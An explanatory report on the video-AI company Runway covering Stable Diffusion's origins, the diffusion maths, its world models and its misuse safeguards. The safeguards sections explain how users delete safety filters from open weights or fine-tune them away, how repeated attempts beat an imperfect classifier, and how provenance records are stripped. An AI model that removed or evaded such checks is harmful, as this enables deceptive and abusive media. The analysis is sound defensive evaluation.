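# Runway: its video models, its safeguards against misuse and the copyright suits against it

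## The company and its part in Stable Diffusion

Runway AI, Inc. is a New York company that builds generative AI models, chiefly for video. Cristóbal Valenzuela, Alejandro Matamala Ortiz and Anastasis Germanidis founded it in 2018. Valenzuela and Matamala, from Chile, and Germanidis, from Greece, were classmates in the Interactive Telecommunications Program at New York University's Tisch School of the Arts. Valenzuela had earlier taught design in Chile, where he began to study what artists could do with AI, according to NYU Tisch's *Cristóbal Valenzuela*. The company's first product was a platform for running machine-learning models inside media software. According to Turing Post's *Runway Chronicles*, the founders wanted people who couldn't code to be able to use such models, much as designers use Adobe's programs.

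On 10 February 2026 Runway announced a $315 million funding round led by the investment firm General Atlantic, with Nvidia, AMD Ventures and Adobe Ventures also taking part. Valenzuela (2026), in *New Funding to Scale World Simulation*, said the money would pay for training the next generation of "world models", which predict how a scene will change, including in response to a user's or a robot's actions. Bloomberg Law's *AI Video Startup Runway Valued at $5.3 Billion With New Funding* (2026) attributes the $5.3 billion valuation to a person familiar with the deal who asked for anonymity. Runway was reportedly valued at over $3 billion in its previous round, in April 2025, and was then aiming for $300 million in yearly revenue by the end of that year, according to SiliconANGLE's *World model startup Runway closes $315M funding round* (2026). The company has raised more than $860 million in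 total. Later in February 2026 Germanidis, who had led its research, became co-CEO with Valenzuela, a change that Runway's *New Leaders to Support Our Next Phase of Growth* (2026) presents as a formality.

Runway's *Building Real-World Intelligence* describes the company's three current lines of business. Runway Creative is an online workspace for generating and editing video, images and sound, with more than 60 million users by the company's count. Runway Dev gives programmers access to models from Runway and other laboratories. Runway Robotics sells simulation, which lets customers test robot-control software inside a generated scene or generate synthetic data to train it. The company has also opened a research hub in Paris. In JDN's *Anastasis Germanidis (Runway)* (2026), Germanidis described robotics and video games as the company's next markets.

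Valenzuela told Fortune (2025) that the large AI laboratories had been "very obsessed with simulating the human mind", which he thought might be the wrong approach in the long run. Runway instead wants to simulate the physical world. Turing Post also quotes him making a comparison with cameras, saying that nobody ever thought of restricting their progress.

Before releasing its first video model in 2023, Runway helped make Stable Diffusion, an image generator that came out in August 2022 and that anyone could download. Runway's later models and its legal position both stem from that project.

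### Diffusion

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, a generator that learns to remove noise step by step until it can turn pure noise into an image. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that the method could produce high-quality pictures. They start from a training image $x_0$, a long list of pixel values. A fixed procedure with nothing to learn then shrinks those values slightly and adds a little random noise, and does so $T$ times over. If $\beta_t$ is the variance of the noise at step $t$, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is the product of all the factors $(1-\beta)$ up to that step, one can jump straight to any step:

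$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is noise from a standard normal distribution. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps and raised $\beta_t$ evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. On that schedule the original image has a weight of about 0.28 at step 500 and about 0.006 at step 1,000, by which point it is gone for all practical purposes.

The learning lies in the way back. A neural network receives the noisy image and the step number and has to estimate the noise in it. In training, the computer picks an image, a step and some noise at random, mixes them by the formula above, and adjusts the network to shrink the squared difference between the estimate and the real noise. To make a new picture it begins with pure noise and repeats

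$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

from the last step down to the first. Here $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ is the network's estimate, $z$ is a fresh draw of noise and $\sigma_t$ sets how much of it goes back in (none at the final step). Each pass takes away a small part of the estimated noise, and with 1,000 steps one picture costs 1,000 runs of the network.

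Ho and colleagues also measured how many bits their model would need to store an image exactly, and found that most of those bits described detail too fine for people to perceive.

### Latent diffusion

A diffusion model that works on pixels spends much of its computation on details nobody will see. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) estimated that training the strongest pixel models took 150 to 1,000 days on one V100, a data-centre graphics chip, and that producing 50,000 samples took about five days on the newer A100. They proposed compressing the images first and running the diffusion model on the compressed versions.

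The compressor is an autoencoder, a pair of networks. The encoder $\mathcal{E}$ turns an image $x$ into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$, and the decoder $\mathcal{D}$ turns the latent back into an image that should look the same as the original. The researchers trained the pair once, with a penalty for visible differences and another network that learned to distinguish reconstructed patches from real ones, which discourages blur. They then kept the autoencoder fixed and trained the diffusion model on latents.

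Stable Diffusion's encoder shrinks each side of the image by a factor of eight. A 512 by 512 pixel colour image holds 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 values. Its latent, a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers at each point, holds 16,384 values, or 1/48 as many.

Computing time does not fall by the same factor. Rombach and colleagues compared pixel and latent models of equal size on inpainting, the task of filling a hole in a picture, using a milder compression factor of four per side. The latent models trained about three times as fast, generated 512-pixel images about five times as fast, and scored better on FID, a statistical measure of the distance between generated and real images. Of the compression factors tested, from 1 to 32, those from 4 to 16 worked best. The smallest factors made training slow, and the largest discarded information that the diffusion model could not restore.

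What remains is to make the picture follow a caption. A text encoder $\tau_\theta$ converts the caption $y$ into a series of vectors, and layers inside the denoising network, known as cross-attention layers, let every position in the latent draw on the vectors most relevant to it. The training loss is then

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\,t,\,\tau_\theta(y)) - \epsilon \rVert^2\,\right]$$

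Here $L$ is the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, and $\epsilon$ is the noise that the computer added, drawn from the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The step $t$ is a random whole number from 1 to $T$, and $z_t$ is the latent $\mathcal{E}(x)$ with the amount of noise for that step mixed in. The network's estimate of the noise, given the noisy latent, the step and the caption, is $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y))$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights, the model's learned numbers. The double bars with the small 2 stand for the sum of the squared errors over all entries, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images, captions, noise and steps. Apart from the caption and the switch from pixels to latents, this is the same loss as in 2020.

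To generate an image, the computer fills a latent-sized grid with noise, removes the noise in steps guided by the caption, and decodes the result once. Rombach and colleagues trained a text-to-image model of this kind, with 1.45 billion weights, on LAION-400M, a public list of web image addresses with captions. They got much better pictures by using classifier-free guidance, in which the network estimates the noise both with and without the caption, and the program exaggerates the difference. This improved FID from 23.31 to 12.63 (lower is better) on a standard set of captioned photographs. Stable Diffusion kept the design but took its text encoder from an existing model, CLIP, whereas the 2021 team had trained its own along with the denoiser.

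The 2021 paper warned that cheaper image generation would also make it easier to create and spread manipulated images, and that deepfakes disproportionately harm women.

### Who made Stable Diffusion

The method came largely from German universities. Four of the paper's five authors, Robin Rombach, Andreas Blattmann, Dominik Lorenz and Björn Ommer, gave Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich and Heidelberg University as their affiliation, and the paper acknowledges funding from a German federal ministry and the German Research Foundation. The fifth, Patrick Esser, is listed with a separate affiliation. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* places him at Runway and names him and Rombach as the leaders of the Stable Diffusion project.

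When the hosts of the podcast Acquired suggested that Runway's founding team might be latent diffusion's primary authors, Valenzuela replied that "we are the co-authors" and called the work a collaboration with LMU Munich. Later in the same answer, he gave Runway a larger share, describing a model "made by Runway in LMU Munich". The first description fits the paper's author list better, because the list has four people from universities and one from Runway, who is not a founder.

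Stability AI, a start-up that financed open AI models, supplied the computing power. It trained the model over about a month on its cluster of 4,000 A100 chips, using 256 of them for a total of about 150,000 chip-hours at a cost of roughly $600,000. The training images came through LAION, a German non-profit that Stability AI also funded. LAION had compiled a list of about five billion captioned images. The core of the training data was LAION-Aesthetics, a subset selected for beauty by a scoring model trained on early testers' ratings. Latent Space's *How Open Source is eating AI* similarly credits the Munich group and Runway with the models and code, and Stability AI with funding the computing.

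### Version 1.5 and the dispute over it

With the credit so divided, it was unclear who could decide on a new release. Version 1.4 was the first released to the public, in August 2022. Version 1.5 appeared on Runway's page at Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and the earliest entries in the history of Hugging Face's *stable-diffusion-v1-5* (2022) are dated 20 October 2022. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, training began from the weights of version 1.2 and ran for 595,000 more steps on LAION-Aesthetics images at 512 by 512 pixels. The trainers left out the caption one time in ten, which trains the network to make the captionless estimate that guidance needs.

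Stability AI objected at once. In *Legal issue(s)*, a public thread on the model's page, Hugging Face employee julien-c reported that Stability AI had asked for the model's removal and called it a leak of its intellectual property. Hugging Face said it knew of no agreements between Stability AI and Runway, flagged the page as disputed while it waited for a formal legal request, and invited both companies to explain their positions publicly. Valenzuela replied that version 1.5 continued Esser and Rombach's published research, that there had been "no breach of IP", and that Runway thanked Stability AI "for the compute donation to retrain the original model". Stability AI's legal team then withdrew the request, and Hugging Face closed the thread.

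Stability AI gave no reason there for either step. Some commenters guessed that it had been holding the model back to make sexual deepfakes harder to produce. Others pointed to the licence, which grants everyone a perpetual and irrevocable right to reproduce and distribute the model and anything derived from it. Version 1.5 derives from 1.2, so this is a good argument that Runway was free to publish weights it lawfully held. It would not settle whether Runway had privately promised Stability AI to wait, and neither company published a contract. It is also unclear from Valenzuela's note of thanks whose staff did the retraining, which is relevant because Runway now argues in court that it did not train the model.

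### Why published weights cannot be recalled

If Runway had kept version 1.5 on its own servers, it could have switched the model off in response to Stability AI's request. A company that hosts a model can check each prompt before the model processes it and each output before the user receives it. It can also refuse prompts, close accounts and quickly tighten its filters. Most of Runway's customers use hosted versions of its video generators, through the online workspace or the programming interface.

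In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, Willison (2022) wrote that the crucial difference from OpenAI's DALL-E was that "they released the whole thing." The weights file and freely available code make up the complete generator, which Stability AI said ran on consumer hardware in under 10 gigabytes of graphics memory. Any included safety filter runs on the user's machine, so the user can delete it. Commenters on the version 1.5 thread said people had quickly done this with version 1.4. Users can also train their copy further. Lawfare gives the example of "badLlama", a variant of Meta's open language model Llama whose makers had removed all the original safeguards.

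The weights came with written conditions, but these bind only people who choose to follow them or whom someone can find and sue. A copy of the version 1.5 model card on Hugging Face gives research as the only intended use and lists forbidden uses, though Willison noted that the licence allowed commercial use.

Deleting a model also does not remove copies that others have already made. Runway later took down its version 1.5 page, but another user put the same weights back on the same website as an "archival re-upload", according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*. Removal can still make a model harder for casual users to find. The argument in the 2022 thread that "the genie was already out of the bottle" with version 1.4 was right about that version, but it does not apply to an improved model that is still private, because the owner can still choose not to release it.

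On 11 November 2026, Runway again published a model's weights, this time for Praxis-1, a 27-billion-parameter model that controls robots, under a licence that permits commercial use. In *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026), the company says it did so because robot makers need to run, inspect and adapt such a model on their own terms.

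## From video generation to world models

Gen-1, Runway's first video model, came out in 2023 and edited existing footage. A user uploaded a clip with a description or picture of the look they wanted, and the model redrew the clip to match. Gen-1 grew directly out of Stable Diffusion. Patrick Esser, who co-led that project, was the lead author of the Gen-1 paper, and the model's training started from the weights of a latent diffusion model for still images.

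### Turning an image model into a video model

An image model that redraws each frame separately produces flicker because it doesn't take the other frames into account. In *Structure and Content-Guided Video Synthesis with Diffusion Models*, Esser, Chiu and colleagues (2023) extended an image network to work across time. The network already had convolutions, which combine each point with its neighbours, and attention layers, which let distant points influence each other. After each of these, they added a layer of the same kind that combines the values at one position in the picture across different frames.

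The network treats a still image as a video one frame long, and the new layers switch off for it. Runway could therefore keep training the network on images, of which it had 240 million, compared with 6.4 million video clips. Each training example from a clip was eight frames of 448 by 256 pixels, taken four frames apart, which covers roughly a second of ordinary footage.

Large, well-captioned video collections did not exist, so the team trained on clips without captions and extracted the instructions from the clips. They divided each clip into structure (shapes, positions and movement) and content (colours, style and lighting). For structure, an existing program estimated a depth map of every frame, which records how far each point is from the camera. Edge maps would also have picked up textures and so preserved more of the original appearance. Depth maps still show outlines, so Gen-1 could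 not change an object's shape much. The team also trained on depth maps with varying amounts of blur so that users could choose how closely the result should follow the original.

To represent content, they passed a random frame from the clip through the image encoder of CLIP, the model that also supplied Stable Diffusion's text encoder. This produces a list of numbers that reflects the frame's subject and style but little of its layout. When a user types a description instead, another model converts the text into numbers of the same kind.

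Consistency between frames came partly from an extension of classifier-free guidance. Gen-1 can treat the same noisy clip either as a video or as a stack of unrelated images, and the program exaggerates the difference between those two predictions as well:

$$\tilde{\mu} = \mu^{\pi}(z_t,t,\varnothing,s) + \omega_t\left[\mu(z_t,t,\varnothing,s) - \mu^{\pi}(z_t,t,\varnothing,s)\right] + \omega\left[\mu(z_t,t,c,s) - \mu(z_t,t,\varnothing,s)\right]$$

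Here $\mu$ is the video model's prediction of a slightly cleaner latent, and $\mu^{\pi}$ is its prediction when it processes each frame separately. The noisy latent is $z_t$, the step is $t$, the structure is $s$ and the content is $c$, while $\varnothing$ means no content. The weight $\omega$ sets how strongly the content affects the result, and $\omega_t$ (the subscript stands for "temporal") sets how strongly the frames are linked. At $\omega_t = 1$ the image predictions cancel out, leaving ordinary guidance. In one example, a pencil sketch of a man, setting $\omega_t$ to 0.5 gave a restless hand-drawn look, and 1.5 gave smoother motion. Higher values also made the video follow the prompt less closely.

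For each of 35 example edits, the team asked five paid annotators whether Gen-1's video or another editing method's better matched the requested description. A majority preferred Gen-1's in about three-quarters of the comparisons. The annotators did not judge smoothness, which the team measured with software. Gen-1 had a clearer advantage in speed over Text2Live, a rival method that needed about ten hours of preparation for a video that Gen-1 edited in about a minute.

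### Later models and their rankings

Gen-2, also from 2023, could make a clip from a text prompt or a still image, without source footage. Gen-3 Alpha followed in 2024 with better motion and detail, and Contrary Research describes it as the base of Runway's editing tools at the time. Gen-4, released in 2025, could use reference pictures to keep a character or object looking the same from shot to shot.

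Runway disclosed much less about these models than about Gen-1. Its own list of publications, *Research Papers*, has no paper on Gen-4 or its successor, Gen-4.5. An outside researcher can work out Gen-1's layers, training stages and dataset sizes from its paper, but not those of the models that Runway's customers now use. The source of the later training videos is in dispute, and plaintiffs allege that Runway took some from YouTube.

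When it launched Gen-4.5 on 1 December 2025, Runway (2025) attributed the improvement to more efficient use of training data and new techniques for the last stages of training. It also reported first place on the text-to-video ranking of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, with 1,247 Elo points. Artificial Analysis shows people pairs of clips without naming the models and asks which they prefer. Elo, a system from chess, turns such results into ratings. If one model is $d$ points ahead of another, its expected share of wins is

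$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A 20-point lead gives an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 0.891), or about 53%, which few viewers would notice from a handful of clips. A 100-point lead gives 64%. Only the gaps between scores matter, and they change as new models join and more people vote.

Runway's website still described Gen-4.5 as the company's most advanced video generator in November 2026, but competing models had advanced since its launch. Generated sound was now standard (Gen-4.5 gained it in December 2025), typical clips ran for 15 to 30 seconds, and a model with downloadable weights was in Artificial Analysis's top three, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026). On Arena, a separate site that runs its own blind votes, ByteDance's Seedance models ranked sixth and seventh and Alibaba's Wan 3.0 ranked eighth in the week to 15 November, according to *AI大模型周榜*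 (2026), a weekly report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Gen-4.5's launch score is a year old and does not indicate its current rank.

Runway also depends less on winning these contests than it once did, because it sells its rivals' models too. Runway's *Product Updates & Changelog* for autumn 2026 lists Seedance 2.5 Flash, several versions of the Chinese video model Kling, and Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash. The company advertised unlimited use of Seedance 2.5 to attract subscribers to its Max plans.

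### Generating frames in real time

A standard video diffusion model refines all the frames of a clip together over dozens of steps, which takes seconds or minutes. That works for an advertisement but not for a game, where the next frame depends on what the player has just done. *Solaris* (Alaluf, Geyer and colleagues, 2026) explains how Runway rebuilt Gen-4.5 to respond immediately. The rebuilt system, also called Solaris, generates a working screen interface as video. In a generated clothing shop, for instance, users can drag a pair of shoes onto a picture of themselves and see themselves wearing them, although no programmer wrote code for that action. The researchers put the longest tolerable delay at about half a second.

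Their first change was to the order of work. In an ordinary clip model, early frames can depend on later ones. Solaris is autoregressive, which means that it produces frames in sequence and conditions each one on those already made. For frames $x_1$ to $x_N$, user actions $a_1$ to $a_N$ and a fixed description $c$, such a model works with the probabilities

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_N \mid a_1,\dots,a_N,c) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},\,a_1,\dots,a_i,\,c)$$

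Each frame still starts as noise, but it now depends only on earlier frames and the user's clicks and drags so far. So the model has to learn what usually follows a click, and the user can change what they're doing at any time.

The team then distilled the model, training a fast version to do in a few denoising steps what the slow one did in dozens. Alaluf and colleagues don't give the exact numbers, but going from 40 steps to 4, for example, would remove 90% of the denoising work for each frame.

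The remaining problem is drift. If a model is trained only to continue real footage, its training doesn't include its own mistakes, but in use it has to continue from frames it generated. A slightly smeared edge gets worse with each new frame, and after a minute the scene may have fallen apart. Runway therefore also trained the fast model on its own outputs, so that it learned to continue from imperfect frames without making them worse. This limits drift but doesn't remove it, and the researchers list coherence over long sessions among their unsolved problems.

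A language model runs alongside Solaris and interprets each of the user's actions. The same drag across a picture of a hand can zoom in on the wrist or measure the hand, depending on the context.

In Runway's own user study, 250 participants compared Solaris with interfaces that Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic language model, had written in code from the same starting images. They thought Solaris followed the instruction better in 62% of comparisons, against 25% for the coded version, and behaved more naturally in 72%, against 21%. The rest were ties. One example asks the camera to pan from a lighthouse balcony down to the waves, which is easy for a video model but very hard to do in web code. The study didn't measure whether people could complete a task such as booking a room. Solaris would probably do worse on such tasks, since producing stable, readable text is also an unsolved problem for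 it.

### Runway's world models

Runway had already used the frame-by-frame approach in GWM-1, its first "general world model". Runway's *Introducing GWM-1* (2025) describes three separate models, each made by training Gen-4.5 further for one purpose. GWM Worlds turns a still scene into a place that a user can move through. GWM Avatars animates a talking character from sound. GWM Robotics predicts what a robot's cameras would show after a given series of commands. Runway says it is working towards a single model, so "general" is an aim for now. DeepLearning.AI's *Coherent, Interactive Worlds* lists GWM-1's size, training data, training methods and performance figures as undisclosed.

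GWM Worlds 2, a research preview from September 2026, generates video at 720p and 24 frames per second, with sound. According to Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026), the user first describes the scene, its characters and its "laws", such as gravity or what a character can do. During play, short text instructions with start and end times make a character swing a sword or a room flood, and a separate input moves the camera. Typing would be too slow, so the demonstration assigns prewritten instructions to keys.

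The model always has access to the opening description and the first frame, but it keeps only a sliding window of the frames after that. A session can therefore run indefinitely, but a player who turns back after a while may find a different room, because the frames that showed the old one are gone. Runway claimed that in the first GWM Worlds, whatever was behind the player would still be there. It says the new version's long-term memory is imperfect and that very quick camera turns can degrade textures and shapes.

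Runway Characters, the product that came out of GWM Avatars, runs at 24 frames per second, so each frame has to be ready in about 41.7 milliseconds. According to the abstract on Runway's research page, the model takes 37 milliseconds per frame, which leaves less than 5 to spare. The character starts to reply 1.75 seconds after the user finishes a sentence.

With Praxis-1, which it calls a "world action model", Runway moved from simulating robots to controlling them. Given a written instruction such as "pick up the tennis ball", the model predicts the upcoming video and the robot's movements together.

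### Whether the models learn how the world works

Runway claims that video teaches a model things that text can't. At the launch of GWM-1, Anastasis Germanidis argued that learning to predict pixels is the best route to general-purpose simulation (Mehta and Bellan, 2025, *Runway releases its first world model*). To predict the next second of a video of a falling glass of water, a model needs some internal representation of weight, breakage and how water moves, most of which nobody ever writes down. Runway also argues that progress in robotics and science requires trial and error, which language models don't get from reading, and that a good simulator would make that trial and error quick and safe.

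The opposing view is that a model can predict most videos well by reproducing how things usually look, without representing any physical law. A model could make attractive clips either way, so Elo rankings cannot show which view is right. Motamed, Culp and colleagues introduced a more direct test, Physics-IQ, in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025). They gave video models, including Runway's Gen-3, the beginnings of videos involving fluids, solid objects, light, magnetism and heat, and had them predict what happened next. They concluded that models may be able to learn some physical principles from observation alone, but that significant challenges remain.

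That result is tentative and applies to a model Runway has since replaced. Runway says that in Gen-4.5 objects move with realistic weight and liquids flow properly, and it illustrates this with clips it chose itself. A realistic clip of a bursting balloon doesn't show that the model would get an unfamiliar case right.

Robotics offers a harder test, because a simulation can be compared with what a real robot did. In *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models*, Chen, Eager Leavitt and colleagues (2026) ran eight policies (programs that choose a robot's movements) inside GWM Robotics and compared the outcomes with real trials. Runway later reported a correlation of 0.95 between the simulated and real results.

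This is the best evidence Runway has published for its claim, though it comes from the company's own staff and covers few policies. If the correlation was calculated from one average per policy, the eight data points are compatible with a true correlation from about 0.74 to 0.99. Correlation also ignores constant errors, so a simulator that added 20 percentage points to every policy's success rate would still have a correlation of 1. Such a simulator could help in choosing the better of two policies, but it would be dangerous to rely on it when deciding whether either was safe to use.

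Outside researchers have found similar agreement with a different model. In *WorldGym*, Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues (2025) built a video model that responds to robot actions. They started it from single images of real robot scenes and had a vision-language model judge whether each simulated attempt succeeded. The simulated success rates correlated highly with those of the real robots.

A world model used to test robots can also overstate how well they perform. *Scaling Real-World Robot Policy Evaluation via Discrete Diffusion World Model* warns that world models can "self-correct" failures. A gripper that should miss the cup picks it up anyway, and the test records a success. The paper blames designs that treat the robot's commands as background information instead of as the cause of what happens next, and reports that adding more failed attempts to the training data does not fully fix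 the problem. Training a model to produce likely video may encourage this behavior, since people mostly film hands that succeed in picking up the cup. For judging robots, then, following the commands faithfully over a long run matters more than making any few seconds look real.

Praxis-1 offers another test of the claim, since pretraining on video should make a better robot controller if video teaches physics. Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) compares pretraining on ordinary web video with pretraining on footage of robots controlled remotely by people, which is far more expensive to collect. After fine-tuning, the average error in placing an object was 16.1 centimetres with web video and 16.0 with robot footage, a difference well within the margin of error. This supports Runway's argument that cheaper web video can replace robot footage. It is weaker evidence of physical understanding,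 because 16 centimetres is a large error when placing an object on a plate or in a box.

Nvidia, which has invested in Runway, runs the RoboLab-120 leaderboard, where Praxis-1 succeeded in 46.2% of 1,200 attempts. FLUX 3 Action reached 42.9%, Cosmos3 Nano 36.8% and π0.5 28.0%. If the attempts are independent, the standard error of a difference between two models is about two percentage points, so chance could explain Praxis-1's 3.3-point lead over FLUX 3 Action but not its 18.2-point lead over π0.5. Praxis-1 did better on SimplerEnv, a simulated test, where it reached 80.0% after fine-tuning on a Google robot that was absent from its original training data. Google's own policy for that robot scored 52.4%. Video pretraining seems to give robots a useful start, although Praxis-1, the leading model of this type on Nvidia's list, still failed in more than half of its attempts there.

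## Preventing and tracing misuse

A model that imitates the physical world well can also fake a recording of a real person. Runway tries to block harmful requests and make finished clips traceable, which it can do because it hosts its video models. Neither safeguard covers the copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that people downloaded.

### What happens to a request

Runway says that before it launches a model, it filters the training data, trains the model further to avoid certain harmful content, and has people and automated tools attack it, a practice known as red teaming. Its safety page doesn't include red-teaming results, so outsiders can't tell what the testers got a model to produce or what Runway then fixed.

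Runway's *Usage Policy*, last updated on 6 March 2026, bans sexual content involving children, adult nudity, explicit sex, gore, graphic violence, and the promotion of terrorism, hatred or self-harm. Users may not use someone's image or voice without permission, impersonate people or organisations, deliberately mislead others, or try to copy the style of a known living artist. Runway applies its rules more strictly when a clip shows a child. Its interactive characters may not have the face or voice of anyone under 18, aim to attract users under 18, or give medical, legal or financial advice.

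Software can enforce only some of these rules. A program can detect nudity in a picture, but it can't determine whether the person in an uploaded photograph agreed to its use, or whether the user will post a fake speech as satire or as news.

Moderation classifiers, models that label content as allowed or forbidden, check the text and any uploaded pictures in a request, then check the result before the user receives it. Runway's *Account Suspensions for Usage Violations* says this scan covers all inputs and outputs. The safety page doesn't explain how moderation works for live video. Runway Characters has less than 5 milliseconds to spare per frame, so a check on each frame would have to fit within that time or run alongside the video and interrupt it a moment late.

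Developers pay as much for a blocked request as for a successful one, according to Runway's *Content Moderation System*, and Runway suspends accounts that have too many requests blocked. Developers can also ask for a less strict check on recognisable public figures. *Foundations for Safe Generative Media* (Ghadiyaram, 2024), a post on Runway's site, described a stricter approach, with safeguards to stop users depicting known personalities. A studio with an actor's consent has a good reason to want the looser setting, but it makes Runway rely more on the developer's honesty.

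Human reviewers handle user reports and appeals against suspension. People who find a suspicious clip elsewhere can report it through the web form in Runway's *Reporting Harmful or Illegal Content*. If an appeal fails, the user loses the account, everything stored in it and the rest of the subscription fee.

If Runway learns of child sexual abuse material, it suspends all the accounts involved and reports the material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US centre that passes such reports to the police. US law requires companies to make these reports. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts more than 182,000 reports that year of offenders possessing, making or trying to make AI-generated abuse material. NCMEC also publishes a table of reports by company, which can give an outside count of this kind of enforcement. Runway's own safety pages have no figures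 for blocked requests, suspensions or successful appeals.

Runway also promises less in its contract than on its safety pages. Its *Terms of Use Agreement*, dated 11 May 2026, reserves "the right, but not the obligation" to review inputs and outputs, and says the company "does not generally monitor user activity". That is hard to reconcile with scanning everything. The most likely explanation is that Runway does scan but doesn't want to be legally obliged to. It could therefore cut back its checks without breaking its agreement with customers.

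It is even less clear which rules apply to the outside models that Runway sells, such as ByteDance's Seedance. Runway didn't choose the training data for those models, but it can still check inputs and outputs. The models' makers may also run their own filters. Google Cloud, for example, lists filter categories for video that include hate, violence and child safety. Scenario, another company that resells these models, says in its *Content Policy & Copyright* that each model's maker sets the content rules and that Scenario cannot override a block. It describes Seedance as more permissive than Kling with playful scenes but strict about weapons. Runway's usage policy, safety page and developer guide don't explain whether both Runway's filters and the model maker's apply, or what happens when one blocks something the other allows.

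### How accurate the filter was

Runway's published accuracy figures date from October 2024, when Ghadiyaram compared its in-house visual filter with the best outside service the company had tested. Recall is the share of harmful items that a filter catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful. The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

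$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Ghadiyaram did not report precision, but the formula gives about 79% for Runway, calculated as 0.83 × 0.88 / (2 × 0.88 − 0.83).

Precision also depends on how common harmful items are. If $h$ is the harmful share of all items and $f$ is the false-positive rate, then

$$P = \frac{hR}{hR + (1-h)f}$$

Solving for $h$ with Runway's numbers gives about 0.10, so roughly a tenth of the test items were harmful. The outside service's numbers give nearly the same share, as expected if both filters were tested on the same items.

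| | Runway's filter | Best outside service |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 83% | 70% |
| Recall | 88% | 79% |
| False-positive rate | 2.8% | 5.6% |
| Precision on the test set (calculated) | 79% | 63% |
| Precision if 1% of items were harmful (calculated) | 24% | 12% |

Real traffic probably contains a much smaller share of harmful requests. If the share is 1%, a million items would include 10,000 harmful ones, of which the filter would catch 8,800 and miss 1,200. It would also flag 27,720 of the 990,000 harmless ones, so about three in four flagged items would be harmless. Runway's filter was still clearly better than the alternative. But a developer who sent 1,000 harmless images could expect about 28 blocks, which is a problem when repeated blocks lead to suspension.

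Runway still needs to suspend accounts, because a filter that misses 12% of harmful items is weak against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance of getting through, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 72% of the time. Runway's defence therefore depends on how soon it suspends repeat offenders, which it doesn't publish. The 2024 figures also average over all kinds of harmful content, so they could hide a category the filter handles poorly, and Runway has had two years to change the filter since then.

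Independent tests would be more informative, but two prominent ones from October 2025 left Runway out. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL, 2025) gave 50 antisemitic and hateful prompts to four video tools, which produced videos at least 40% of the time. In *OpenAI's Sora*, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) got Sora 2 to make realistic videos of 16 out of 20 false claims. These results show that large companies' filters can fail often, but not whether Runway's are better. The ADL's test included Google's Veo 3, which Runway has offered through its programming interface, according to Sacra's *Workflow ownership over model exclusivity*. However, the ADL didn't test Veo 3 through Runway, whose own checks might have changed the result.

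### Whether viewers can tell

If a deceptive clip gets through, viewers may not notice. In January 2026 Runway showed 1,043 people 20 five-second clips each, half of them real and half made by Gen-4.5, and asked which were which. They were right 57.1% of the time, according to Runway's *The Turing Reel*. They did better with faces, hands and human actions (58% to 65%) than with animals and architecture (45% to 47%), where they scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Anastasis Germanidis told The Information that the idea for the test came when Runway's employees began struggling to tell real clips from generated ones.

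Runway's headline claim was that over 90% of people could not reliably tell real clips from generated ones. To pass, people had to get at least 15 of 20 clips right, and 99 people (9.5%) did. By guessing alone, 2.1% of people would reach 15, or about 22 of the 1,043. If everyone had the same 57.1% chance of getting each clip right, about 83 would reach 15, not many fewer than the actual 99.

The headline result is partly due to the test being short. Someone who can spot the right answer 70% of the time has a useful skill, but would still score below 15 in 58% of attempts. The average of 57.1% is better evidence because it is based on more than 20,000 judgements, and it supports Runway's broader point that most people do poorly.

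Runway ran the study itself, in the week it released the feature being tested, but it generated each clip only once instead of picking the best of several. Each generated clip started from the first frame of a real video, so the opening picture had no generated mistakes for viewers to catch. Clips made from text alone might be easier to spot. But the design resembles one worrying use, animating a genuine photograph.

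### Signed records and watermarks

Runway concluded from the study that detection by eye is not enough to establish trust. It attaches C2PA metadata, a signed record of where a file came from and how it was made, to all its outputs. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which maintains the standard, also calls these records Content Credentials.

The program that makes a clip first records that the clip is new, that AI generated it, and which tool did so and when. C2PA calls these statements assertions. The program also computes a hash of the video, a short code that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the data. It bundles the assertions with the hash, signs the bundle with a secret key, and embeds the signed record in the file, along with a certificate that links the key to the signer.

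Anyone can check the file by uploading it to a free website. The checking program recomputes the hash and compares it with the recorded one, which reveals changes to the video. It then tests the signature, which reveals changes to the record. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), the result is "valid" if everything is intact and "trusted" if the signer is also on C2PA's list of approved signers. If the program finds no record, the clip may be real, it may come from a tool that doesn't add signed records, or someone may have removed the record.

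Removing the record of a video's history takes no skill. The record is stored beside the picture data, so a program that re-encodes the video can leave it out of the new file. A screen recorder copies only what appears on the screen, so its copy lacks the record. Many people who share a clip will remove the record without knowing it existed.

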